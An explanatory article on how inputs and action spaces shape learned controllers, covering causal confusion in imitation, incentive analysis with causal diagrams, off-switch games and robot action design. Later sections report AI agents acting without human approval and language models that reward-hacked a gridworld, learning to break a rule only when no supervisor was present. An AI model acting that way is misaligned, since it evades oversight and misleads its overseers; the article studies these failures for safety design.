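Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and changed the training. The part of the network that processes camera images also had to predict the car's speed, which encouraged it to learn visual cues such as free road ahead and traffic light states. The policy could then rely less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, the success rate rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic it rose from 13% to 24%, and some cars still got stuck.

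Comparisons like these need several training runs. Two of the policies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. One had many more collisions, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. A designer who trains one policy with an input and one without it could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the input.

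### Hiding an input some of the time

Another compromise is to hide the suspect input at random during training. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) did this for a self-driving car at Waymo. The network received a drawing of the scene from above, which included a trail of the car's positions over the past eight seconds. In the recordings used for training, a car about to stop at a stop sign has already begun to slow down, so the network could learn to stop whenever the trail showed braking. When driving the car itself, it would then never begin to brake for a stop sign. The researchers therefore erased the trail, apart from the current position, in half of the training examples, so that in those examples the network had to use other cues, such as the sign itself.

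It is unclear how much this helped, because every version the researchers tested included it. The simplest version, which added only this to cloning, stopped correctly at signs and red lights in simulation. But it hit the parked car in about half of the scenarios that had one, and it never recovered when they started it off-centre and at an angle on a curved road. The final version, which was also trained on artificial mistakes and with penalties for collisions, recovered from all of these starts. Yet the simplest version had the lower error on recorded driving, so a test on recordings again gave the worse driver the better score.

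Bansal and colleagues also checked directly what the final policy responded to. They ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop sign drawn in, and another 20 with and without other vehicles, keeping everything else the same. The policy behaved correctly in all of them. This test resembles switching the brake light on by hand much more closely than measuring held-out error does.

de Haan and colleagues tried a broader form of this remedy, hiding any of the variables at random instead of only past motion. It helped in MountainCar, Hopper and UpNDown but not in Pong or Enduro.

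### Searching for the right inputs

The method that de Haan and colleagues propose looks for the subset of variables that the expert actually used. With a pedestrian detector, a speed reading and a brake light there are 2³ = 8 subsets. The method works in four steps:

1. Write each subset as a list G of ones and zeros, with a one for every variable the policy may use.
2. Train a single network for all subsets at once. For each training example, draw G at random, set the excluded variables to zero, and give the network both the remaining values and G itself, so that it knows which variables are missing.
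3. Draw a subset, let its policy perform the task once, and record the total reward. Then fit a weight w for each variable to the rewards so far, and draw the next subset with probability proportional to e^(w·G). Variables that go along with high rewards get larger weights, so they appear in later subsets more often.
4. After enough attempts, keep the most probable subset.

In step 3, the designers can consult the expert instead. They run a mixture of the candidate policies to collect situations, and ask the expert what to do in those where the candidates disagree most. They then favour the subsets whose policies give the same answers as the expert. For the car, the most useful questions would be about scenes with a pedestrian and no brake light, or a brake light and no pedestrian.

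Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, but there are only 30 weights to fit if we assume that each variable adds to the score separately. That assumption fails if two variables are useful only together.

In MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of attempts were enough to find the correct variables and recover most of the lost performance. GAIL needed about 1,500 attempts to match this on Hopper. Asking the expert also worked on both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, asking the expert did not help, probably because agreement with the expert's moves predicts the score poorly.

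Images are also difficult because no single pixel corresponds to a pedestrian or a light. For the games, the researchers first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would describe a separate feature of the scene. This step alone lowered performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed the three MountainCar variables, the final score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions to the expert.

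Trial runs also let the bad candidates control the machine. One of the eight driving policies uses only the brake light, so this form of the method should be run in a simulator. It also needs a reward, which behavioural cloning doesn't normally need.

Asking the teacher which things matter may take less effort. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person shows a robot arm how to make coffee, attaches markers to the relevant objects and describes the task in words. If a bowl always stands beside the cup during the demonstrations, the robot could learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl, and some policies trained by other methods did fail when the bowl was gone. CIVIL uses the markers and the description to filter the camera image during training, and the finished policy works without either. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, especially in situations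 absent from the demonstrations.

### Is it confusion about causes?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the diagnosis. They argue that in the experiments with an added previous action, the policy observes all the relevant variables, so there is no hidden confounder. Given unlimited recordings of every possible situation, and a network flexible enough to represent the expert's policy, cloning would give the previous action no weight. They attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable network, and say feedback makes it worse. If a car brakes once by mistake, it observes that it has just braked, which makes it brake again, and soon it is in situations that the expert never recorded.

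Feedback can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose a policy differs from the expert in a fraction ε of the recorded situations and runs for T steps. In the worst case, the expected number of wrong steps grows as T²ε, because one early mistake can make every later step wrong. If the expert also corrects the policy in the situations the policy itself reaches, the number grows only as Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 10 wrong steps and Tε is 0.1.

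Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the network can represent the expert's policy, and more data is enough. At the hardest, it cannot, and the learned policy reaches situations the expert was never in, so someone has to ask the expert again. At the middle level, the expert has been in every situation at least occasionally, and the learned policy meets none of them more than C times as often as the expert did. Cloning then makes at most about TCε errors, or 0.5 in the example if C = 5. A simulator can show which situations the learned policy reaches, and training can give more weight to the expert's recordings of those situations, without asking the expert again.

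The disagreement matters most because the two accounts suggest different remedies. If the first is right, designers should find and remove the misleading input. If the second is right, they can keep it and train the policy for the situations it creates, which is attractive because a controller often needs its past actions to move smoothly. The experiments do not settle which account is right. Some of the policies with an added previous action caught up when given more demonstrations, as Spencer and colleagues would expect. The problem of stopped cars got worse with more data, but the extra hours mostly repeated common situations, so they fell well short of the full coverage the argument assumes. Both accounts imply that an input that reveals the policy's last action is risky when data is limited, and that low error on held-out recordings does not show that the input is harmless.

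The two sides also agree that even unlimited data may not be enough if the expert used something that affects the outcome and that the policy cannot observe.

### When imitation is possible at all

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out exactly when this happens. Their example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, but from above it cannot see the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also used.

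They reduce this to variables that are each 0 or 1. Z stands for the positions and speeds, L for the tail light, X for the driver's action and Y for the reward. A ⊕ B is 1 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise, and ¬L is the opposite of L. The light is L = Z ⊕ U, where U is a fair coin toss. The driver chooses X = Z ⊕ ¬L, and the reward is Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L. Substituting the driver's choice into the reward gives ¬L ⊕ L, which is always 1, so the driver always earns the reward. For an imitator that observes only Z, the light is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it earns the reward half of the time whatever it does, even if it reproduces the recorded frequency of every action exactly.

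The general test uses a causal graph of the task with the arrows that leave the action removed. If some set of the available inputs blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome, a policy that copies the expert's choices from those inputs will achieve the expert's results. If no such set exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee success, although the recorded data sometimes still make it possible to match the expert. In the motorway example, the tail light connects the action to the outcome, and no available input blocks that connection. If the light affected what the driver did but not how well the driving turned out, positions and speeds would be enough.

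Designers do not have to test every set of inputs. According to *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023), if any set passes the test, the set of all available variables that directly or indirectly cause the action or the outcome also passes. This set leaves out a dashboard light, which causes neither. It includes the car's speed, which affects what happens next, so using this set would not get a stopped car moving again. The test shows whether the inputs could be enough with unlimited data, but a policy trained on limited data can still misuse an input from a set that passes.

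*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to a series of actions, working backwards from the last. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) applies this version to a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, whose sensors include a compass that the wind disturbs. The test keeps the position, joint angles and velocities and drops the compass, so a change in the wind no longer affects the policy. All of these results depend on the graph, which the designers have to draw, and the answer may be wrong if they leave out an arrow.

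### The opponent's paddle in Pong

An agent trained by reinforcement learning doesn't imitate an expert, but it can fail in a similar way. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the player has to line up its paddle with the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions a person can read as a tree of simple comparisons. One of these agents largely ignored the ball and moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle.

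This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay. Across 100,000 frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle the more reliable of the two. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both their agents and conventional deep learning agents trained on the screen image fell to the level of random play.

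The agents' scores had not revealed the problem, since they were above the human average. Importance maps, a common method of explanation, had not revealed it either. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision, and they had marked both paddles and the ball, which looked like sensible play.

The researchers removed the opponent from the agent's observations and trained it again. An agent that never receives the opponent's position cannot do worse when the opponent disappears, so the more informative result is its score in the ordinary game. The new agents averaged 17.5, against 17.2 for agents that received everything, so removing the input did not lower the average score. They won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach. The opponent was easy to remove because the agents received a list of objects. For an agent that works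 from pixels, someone would have to erase the opponent's paddle from every frame.

The brake-light policy fails as soon as it takes control, because its own actions break the pattern it learned. The Pong agent's pattern holds as long as the opponent behaves as it did in training, so even testing the agent in play will not reveal the problem unless somebody changes the opponent. Using the opponent's paddle as a proxy for the ball also has a benefit, because an agent that lost sight of the ball could probably still play for a while.

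### Robots without position readings

Learned controllers for robot arms usually receive camera images and readings of the arm's joint angles and hand position. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, removed these readings from the inputs of policies they trained on human demonstrations. The average success rate across their real-world tasks rose from 0% to 85% at table heights absent from training, and from 6% to 64% when they moved objects or robot arms sideways to new positions.

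In one task, the robot had to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. All 300 demonstrations used a table 80 centimetres high. The numbers below are each policy's successes in 30 attempts. The first four policies had one ordinary camera on the wrist, and the last had two wide-angle cameras.

| Table height | With readings | Readings shifted | Noise added to readings | No readings | No readings, wide cameras |
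|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 72 cm | 0 | 30 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 cm | 0 | 30 | 11 | 17 | 29 |

The second policy went from complete failure to complete success when the researchers adjusted its height reading by the difference in table height, so that the reading matched the demonstrations again. The policy had evidently linked actions to absolute heights instead of to the pen. The fourth policy's results are less certain because these counts come to 78% at the two new heights, while the paper elsewhere gives 87% for what appears to be the same arrangement.

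Training on more varied data was a poor substitute for removing the readings. A policy that kept its readings and was trained on demonstrations at ten heights between 75 and 84 centimetres succeeded in only 12% of attempts at 72 and 90 centimetres, just outside that range.

Zhao and colleagues give two conditions for leaving out the readings. One is that the actions must be movements relative to the hand's current position, so that the correct command for a given view of the pen is the same at any table height. Their policies that output absolute hand positions, or either absolute or relative joint angles, still worked at 80 centimetres but failed every time at new heights and positions. The robot's own software still needs the hand's position to carry out a relative movement, so the information is withheld only from the policy.

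The other condition is that the cameras cover everything relevant to the task. With only an overhead camera, the policy without readings succeeded in 22% of attempts at new heights. Adding the two wide-angle wrist cameras raised this to 98%. When the researchers then removed the overhead camera, success rose from 58% to 100% with the pen holder moved sideways, and from 0% to 100% at a table height of 100 centimetres. The overhead image changes with the table's height, but the wrist cameras move with the hand and show much the same view of the pen at any height.

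When the robot was tested in the same arrangement used in training, removing the readings barely changed its success rate, which fell from 100% to 97% for folding a shirt and rose from 90% to 93% for fetching a bottle from a refrigerator. But policies that rely only on cameras can be sensitive to the background, and may need more training when the robot is moved to another place. In two-armed robots, a change in what the idle arm's camera saw occasionally made that arm move unexpectedly, which could injure someone standing beside it. The experiments measured only task completion, so they do not show how often this happened.

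### Another controller's action as an input

A recent experiment suggests that action inputs are still a problem for robot policies. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large pretrained robot policy unchanged and train a small module to correct it. A human operator takes over whenever the robot is about to fail, and the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large policy proposed. The proposed action seems like a natural input for the module.

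In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. With a correction module that did not receive the policy's proposed action, it succeeded in 95%. When the module did receive the proposed action, success fell to 40%, lower than with no correction, and the gripper often hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out.

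The module learns to predict the operator's action minus the proposed action. If the proposal is one of its inputs, the module can reproduce the second part by copying that input with its sign reversed. It then has to predict the operator's entire action, so a small module must learn the whole task from a few interventions, in exactly the situations where the large policy failed. Guo and colleagues prove that with this input the correction problem is equivalent to ordinary behavioural cloning, however much data there is, whereas unlimited data might solve the brake-light problem.

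Their successful module still receives the length of the proposed movement, but not its direction. The length indicates roughly how large a correction should be. The module also receives the robot's joint positions, the same kind of reading that Zhao and colleagues removed. It corrects errors at one site, where an absolute position can be a useful clue, whereas the robots of Zhao and colleagues had to cope with tables at heights they had not encountered before.

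## How can a designer predict which variables will influence the controller?

A designer can draw a diagram of what affects what in the controller's task, usually a causal influence diagram, and use its arrows to work out which variables an optimal policy has reason to use and which it has reason to influence. This requires no training, so the designer can find a risky input before any policy relies on it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves what can be determined from such a diagram when the controller makes a single decision.

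### Reading the arrows

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. The decision node represents the controller's choice, utility nodes represent the quantities it tries to maximize, and structure nodes represent all other variables. As in the causal graphs above, arrows run from cause to effect. The arrows into the decision node come from the variables the controller observes, so they show its observation space. No arrow leaves a utility node, and the arrows never form a loop.

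Whether one variable carries information about another depends on what the controller already observes. The rule for working this out is d-separation, and it rests on three patterns:

```
chain       rain → wet road → skid
fork        wet road ← rain → wipers on
collider    burglar → alarm ← earthquake
```

In the chain, rain makes a skid more likely, but if we already know that the road is wet, we learn nothing more about the skid from hearing that it rained. In the fork, moving wipers suggest a wet road, unless we already know whether it is raining. So observing the middle variable closes the path in a chain or a fork, but it opens the path in a collider. For example, burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but once we know that the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Observing an effect of the alarm, such as a call from the security company, also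 opens the path.

A longer path is open if every three consecutive variables along it form an open path. If no path between two variables is open, they are d-separated, and observing one gives no further information about the other.

### Which observations matter

An observation is material if taking it away lowers the best expected utility that any policy can reach. To establish this, a designer needs the actual probabilities and payoffs. The arrows alone can often show that an observation is not material. Write D for the decision, Pa(D) for its observations, and U(D) for the utility nodes that the decision can affect. An observation X is nonrequisite if

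X ⊥ U(D) | Pa(D) ∪ {D} \ {X},

i.e. if X is d-separated from those utility nodes, given the decision and all the other observations. A nonrequisite observation is never material. An observation that fails this test may or may not be material, but Everitt and colleagues prove that some set of probabilities consistent with the diagram makes it so. No better test is therefore possible from the arrows alone.

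A variable can influence the controller without being an observation. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that forcing the variable to a different value would change the decision in some circumstances. A designer can test for this by deleting the arrow into the decision from each nonrequisite observation. The diagram admits a response incentive if a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision. Otherwise, at least one optimal policy does not respond to the variable.

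### The admissions example

A university wants a program that predicts applicants' grades without treating them differently by race or gender. The program observes each applicant's gender and high school. Everitt and colleagues assume that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the quality of their education and so their grades, and that gender has no effect on grades. With the decision in square brackets and the utility in braces, the arrows are:

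```
race → high school → education → grade → {accuracy}
high school → [prediction]
gender → [prediction]
[prediction] → {accuracy}
```

Gender is nonrequisite. Its only arrow goes to the prediction, and observing the prediction and the high school blocks every path from gender to the accuracy. The high school is requisite because its path to the accuracy through education and grade stays open. Deleting the arrow from gender leaves a directed path from race through high school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race even though race is not an input.

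For example, suppose students average 70 points at school X and 60 at school Y, and 80% of one racial group attend X, compared with 20% of another. The best predictor gives each student their school's average, so its predictions average 68 for the first group and 62 for the second.

Removing the high school from the inputs removes the response incentive. The best prediction is then 65 for every applicant, which raises the mean squared error by 25. But removing the school also makes race useful for predicting grades, which it wasn't while the program observed the school. With an applicant's race, the program could predict 68 or 62 and remove 9 of those 25 points of error. Everitt and colleagues warn that the program may get this information by accident, through an unforeseen correlation between race and another input.

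### Proxy variables

A proxy variable carries information about another variable that the designers have removed or never supplied. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a program that estimates a person's risk of a car accident from their address and marital status. If race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded, then using the address can make the estimate more accurate while also making it vary with race. In their diagram, marital status affects neither accidents nor records, so an optimal program can ignore it, though nothing prevents the program from using it.

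The variable that would help a system most can also be one it does not observe. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. Observing the person's physical activity would help, but the program receives only a step count, from which it partly infers the activity. An estimate of walking distance based only on the step count would add no information, so it is nonrequisite.

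The same test applies to a controller that brakes a car. Suppose it observes the gap to the vehicle ahead in two successive camera frames and, from another sensor, the speed at which the gap is closing:

```
earlier gap → present gap ← closing speed
earlier gap, present gap, closing speed → [braking]
present gap, closing speed, [braking] → {safety}
```

The earlier gap is nonrequisite here. The present gap is a collider, so observing it opens a path from the earlier gap to the closing speed, but the controller also observes that speed, which closes the path. If the designer removes the speed sensor, the path opens and the earlier gap becomes requisite. For example, if the two frames are 0.05 seconds apart and show gaps of 20 and 19.5 metres, the controller can work out that the gap is closing at 10 metres a second. Removing the sensor therefore doesn't remove the response incentive on speed.

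A designer who wants the controller to ignore speed would therefore have to remove the earlier frame and any memory of it too. The controller could then no longer tell a closing gap from a steady one. Repeating the test on the reduced diagram before removing an input is worthwhile, because an input that was redundant in the full diagram may have become the proxy.

### Which variables will the controller try to influence?

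For the action side, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive. Their example is a program that chooses which posts to show someone and tries to maximize clicks:

```
original opinions → model of opinions → [posts]
original opinions → influenced opinions → {clicks}
[posts] → influenced opinions
[posts] → {clicks}
```

Suppose that political posts are the best choice and earn 10 clicks in a session. Now imagine showing the same posts to the same person, but with the opinions they would have formed after a diet of apolitical posts, and suppose that this earns only 7 clicks. Three of the ten clicks then come from the posts' effect on opinions. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable when a difference of this kind exists under every optimal policy. In symbols,

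E[U_(X_d) | pa] ≠ E[U | pa],

where pa is what the controller observes, and U_(X_d) is the utility if the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else follows from the actual decision.

A diagram admits such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. No such path runs through people's original opinions, because the posts come too late to change them. One does run through their influenced opinions, so the program may gain by making people more emotional and hence more predictable.

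Removing either half of the path removes the incentive. A designer can cut the first half, the arrow from the decision to the variable, by changing what the controller's actions can do. For example, a robot arm whose commands cannot affect its emergency stop has no instrumental control incentive on the stop. This is hardly possible for the recommender, since any post may affect the user's opinions. Carey et al. and Everitt et al. therefore cut the second half, from the opinions to the reward, by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions.

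Cutting the path from posts to opinions gives more protection than cutting the path from opinions to the reward. The first cut prevents posts from changing opinions. With only the second, the program gains nothing by changing opinions but may still do so as a side effect, which the definition of the incentive doesn't cover. Proxies can also undo the second cut. If the click predictor learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions include that shift, and the program is again rewarded for manipulation. Carey and colleagues suggest training the predictor on users who each saw only one post.

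The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a design by Stuart Armstrong that alternates between the cuts. A question-answering program earns reward for correct predictions, so it could earn reward by making a self-fulfilling one, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors. To prevent this, a coin toss determines whether people read each answer. If they do, the reward is zero, so the program gains nothing by affecting the world. Otherwise, the program earns reward for accuracy.

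Changing the training method can also remove some control incentives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward. *MONA* (2025) instead trains each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, without passing back reward from later steps. It uses the path test to prove that this limits the incentive to the state the action leads to directly and the rewards for that step.

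### Where the tests can mislead

A missing arrow can make the answer wrong, as it can in the test for imitation. This risk is small for the arrows that show what the program observes and what earns reward, because the designers decide those themselves. The arrows also show only that an incentive is possible, so a designer cannot use them to rank incentives by strength, and they are hard to use for systems whose causal relationships change over time.

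The tests cover a single decision, but most controllers make thousands. Treating the choice of a whole policy as the single decision hides what happens between steps. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gave the first complete test of which observations are worth having when there are several decisions, and left response and control incentives to future work. "Soluble" roughly means that at each later decision, the controller still has any useful information that was available at an earlier one. A controller without memory often breaks this condition, as in the two-state problem. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) addresses these harder cases but does not yet give a complete test.

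For a learned controller, the most serious limit is that the theorems concern optimal policies. A policy trained on limited data may depend on a nonrequisite variable, as the cloned driver depended on the dashboard light. If a test finds no incentive, the policy doesn't need the variable, which is a good reason to consider removing it, but the policy may still use the variable if it remains available.

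### Does hiding information make a system defer to people?

Designers sometimes want a system to have a response incentive, for example to a shutdown button. They might try to encourage deference by restricting what the system observes, since a system with less information has more reason to consult somebody who knows more.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the basis for this idea. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for the human to allow or block it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot has the same objective as the human, but only the human knows U. Suppose U is equally likely to be +4 or −2. Acting at once earns 1 on average, while waiting earns 2 because the human blocks the action when U is −2. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options,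 and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. The incentive to wait can disappear if the human makes mistakes, so a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

In this game the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human and the AI each receive their own observation of the state. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human allows the action or turns the AI off. Both receive the same payoff, so their goals don't conflict.

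In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
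|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (files remain) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern, while the human follows the same rule as before, the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. Asking about legacy code changes nothing on version 2.0, where the human agrees anyway and the files stay where they are. On version 1.0 it does harm, because she refuses code that would have worked. So the AI does better by not asking her about legacy code, even though she is perfectly rational and wants the same thing.

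It is optimal for the AI to always wait if its observations add nothing to the human's, and to never wait if the human's add nothing to the AI's. But between these extremes, moving information from the AI to the human can make the AI defer less.

#### Telling the human more

In a variant of the game there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, again with all combinations equally likely:

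| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she cannot distinguish 1.0 from 1.1. She refuses to let the code run on either, but agrees on 2.0. The AI's best response is always to ask her first, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full version number, she can also agree on 1.1, to gain from code B. With code A, however, asking would then block only the useful run on 1.0 and allow the harmful one on 1.1. The AI therefore does best by running code A without asking. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, but the AI consults her less even though she sees more.

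#### Telling the AI less

In another example the AI offers to fix bugs for a programmer, who may be a novice or an expert. Only the programmer knows which. The fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, so an expert gains less from them:

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An AI that can count the bugs asks when there are few or some, and goes ahead when there are many. When asked, novices say yes and experts say no. This gives the best possible payoff, 11/6. Suppose a cruder sensor merges "some" and "many" into one reading. Bypassing an expert lowers the payoff by 1 when there are some bugs and raises it by 2 when there are many, so on average the AI does better by not asking when it gets the merged reading. It now asks only when there are few bugs, and the payoff falls to 5/3. Here, hiding information makes the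 AI less useful and less deferential, because aliasing merges a situation where it should ask with one where it could safely act.

#### Letting them talk

If the AI can report its whole observation, always waiting becomes optimal again. In the file deletion game, a single bit is enough, because the AI can say whether the code is legacy or modern and the human then runs it only where it works, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Partial communication can make the AI wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game with three possible AI observations in which the AI always waits when it can send no information, almost never waits when it can choose between two messages, and always waits again when it can choose among three.

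Garber and colleagues repeated the analysis with a human who infers nothing from the fact that the AI asked. The AI could still defer less when the human knew more or when the AI knew less, so these results don't depend on an unrealistically clever human.

A different failure can occur when a human doesn't treat a controller's question as a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way if it grabs an item. The grab is worth −840 if the bracket fails and +430 if it holds. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of failure at 30%, so she expects a gain of 49 and would approve the grab if asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot grabs the item without asking, and the bracket fails. If she took the question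 as a warning, she would stop the robot, and the total loss would be 100. The robot needs a credible way to share what its sensors show, and removing the bracket from its observations would only make the accident harder to avoid. The robot in Tong's model can only proceed or ask, but an action that cancels the grab would also solve the problem when the robot is sure that the operator would object if she knew about the bracket.

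Garber and colleagues built their examples to prove that the reversals are possible, and leave open how often they would occur in real systems. Their game has one round, asking carries no penalty, and both players follow the best pair of policies, which a learned policy may not find. The examples do show that a less informed AI does not always defer more.

Designers who need deference can get it more directly by restricting the action space so that the AI cannot act without approval. In the file deletion game, this restriction lowers the best payoff from 7/4 to 5/4, which the pair can reach if the AI discards legacy code and asks about modern code. With the one-bit message, the restriction does not lower the best payoff.

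#### When the system can see its supervisor

Hiding information looks more promising when the information is about the supervision itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld in which the agent can see whether its supervisor is present, and loses 30 points for stepping on a shortcut tile only if the supervisor is there. The designers want it to take the longer route either way. The agent observes the supervisor's presence, which also affects the reward, so the diagram admits a response incentive on it. The supervisor is present half of the time, so if the agent could not observe this, it would lose 15 points on average by taking the shortcut. It loses 1 point for each extra step, so the best policy would always take the longer route if that added fewer than 15 steps. But Leike and colleagues regard other clues to the supervisor's presence as unavoidable,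 and any of these could serve as a proxy.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), language models played a text version of this game. Without training on it, all four models tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of visible reward but only 13 on the hidden safety score, which always includes the penalty. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 40 points of visible reward, roughly the maximum, and about 25 on the safety score. A policy that avoids the tile only when the supervisor is present would get about these two scores, so training seems to have taught the model to use its observation of the supervisor to decide when to take the shortcut, which the designers did not want.

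## How does the form of the action space change behaviour?

The form of the action space determines how much of a movement the policy has to work out and how much a conventional controller handles. A policy that commands motor torques has to hold a robot arm up against gravity, whereas one that commands hand positions can leave this to the controller. The form also affects how errors build up, how well a policy trained in simulation works on a real machine, and which actions an untrained policy tries most often. Most experiments on these effects measured task success, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety.

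### Levels of command

A policy can command a robot arm at roughly four levels.

| Command | What the layer below does | What the policy must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | Nothing, or only cancels gravity | The arm's weight, momentum and geometry, and how hard to push |
| Joint angle or speed | Adjusts the torques to keep each joint on target | Which joint angles bring the hand where |
| Hand position or speed | Also converts hand movements into joint movements | Where the hand should go |
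| A goal, such as a grasping point | Plans and carries out the whole movement | What to aim for |

For joint commands, the layer below often uses a formula such as

torque = K · (target angle − actual angle) + D · (target speed − actual speed).

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring of stiffness K, and the second damps the movement. This layer usually runs much faster than the policy, so if someone knocks the arm, the layer starts correcting the deviation before the policy issues its next command.

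Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019), in *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, trained simulated arms at several of these levels. One was impedance control, in which the layer below makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. In one task, the arm had to push a thin upright block across a table without toppling it. With one learning algorithm, the arm reached the researchers' standard after 210,000 steps under impedance control and 590,000 with torque commands. With another, it took 180,000 steps under impedance control and never reached the standard with torque commands, even with a correction that cancelled gravity. Because a spring gives way on contact, the impedance policy pushed gently almost by default, while the torque policy had to learn to do so.

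A position command limits force only if the designers also limit the spring's stiffness and the distance between the hand and its target. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a hand at rest on a table presses down with 10 newtons if its target is one centimetre below the table top, and with 200 newtons if the target is 20 centimetres below.

Limits on a robot's hand do not carry over to its joints, or the reverse. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) explains that limits on the hand regulate its contact with the surroundings, while limits on the joints mainly protect the robot itself. Suppose an arm with two half-metre links draws its hand straight back towards the shoulder at 10 centimetres a second. The elbow has to turn at about 23 degrees a second if it is bent by 60 degrees, but at about 131 degrees a second if the arm is nearly straight, with a bend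 of 10 degrees. A shoulder turning at a modest 57 degrees a second, meanwhile, swings the hand of the outstretched arm at a metre a second.

### Absolute and relative commands

At any of these levels, the policy can command an absolute target ("put the hand at this point") or a change ("move the hand two centimetres to the left"). Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, compared the two in more than 13,000 trials on real robots, with over 500 models trained by behavioural cloning. The robots touched cubes, picked up cups and placed them on plates. The researchers scored each trial on progress, for example giving half marks for touching the cup and full marks for lifting it.

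The researchers used two kinds of policy. A regression policy predicts one sequence of actions for each observation. A flow-matching policy turns random noise into a sequence, which lets it represent several different good ways of moving. With one arm and 250 demonstrations per task, the average scores out of 100 were:

| Policy | Hand, absolute | Hand, change | Joints, absolute | Joints, change |
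|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 69.0 | 89.6 | 77.3 | 88.0 |
| Flow matching | 74.0 | 91.4 | 85.0 | 95.9 |

Policies that predicted changes in position did better than those that predicted absolute positions in all four comparisons, by 20.6 points for the regression policy with hand commands. A policy that outputs a change mostly needs the cup's position relative to the hand, while one that outputs an absolute position has to compute where the cup is in the robot's coordinates from the camera images. This is also why the robot policies without position readings worked at new table heights only when they output relative hand movements.
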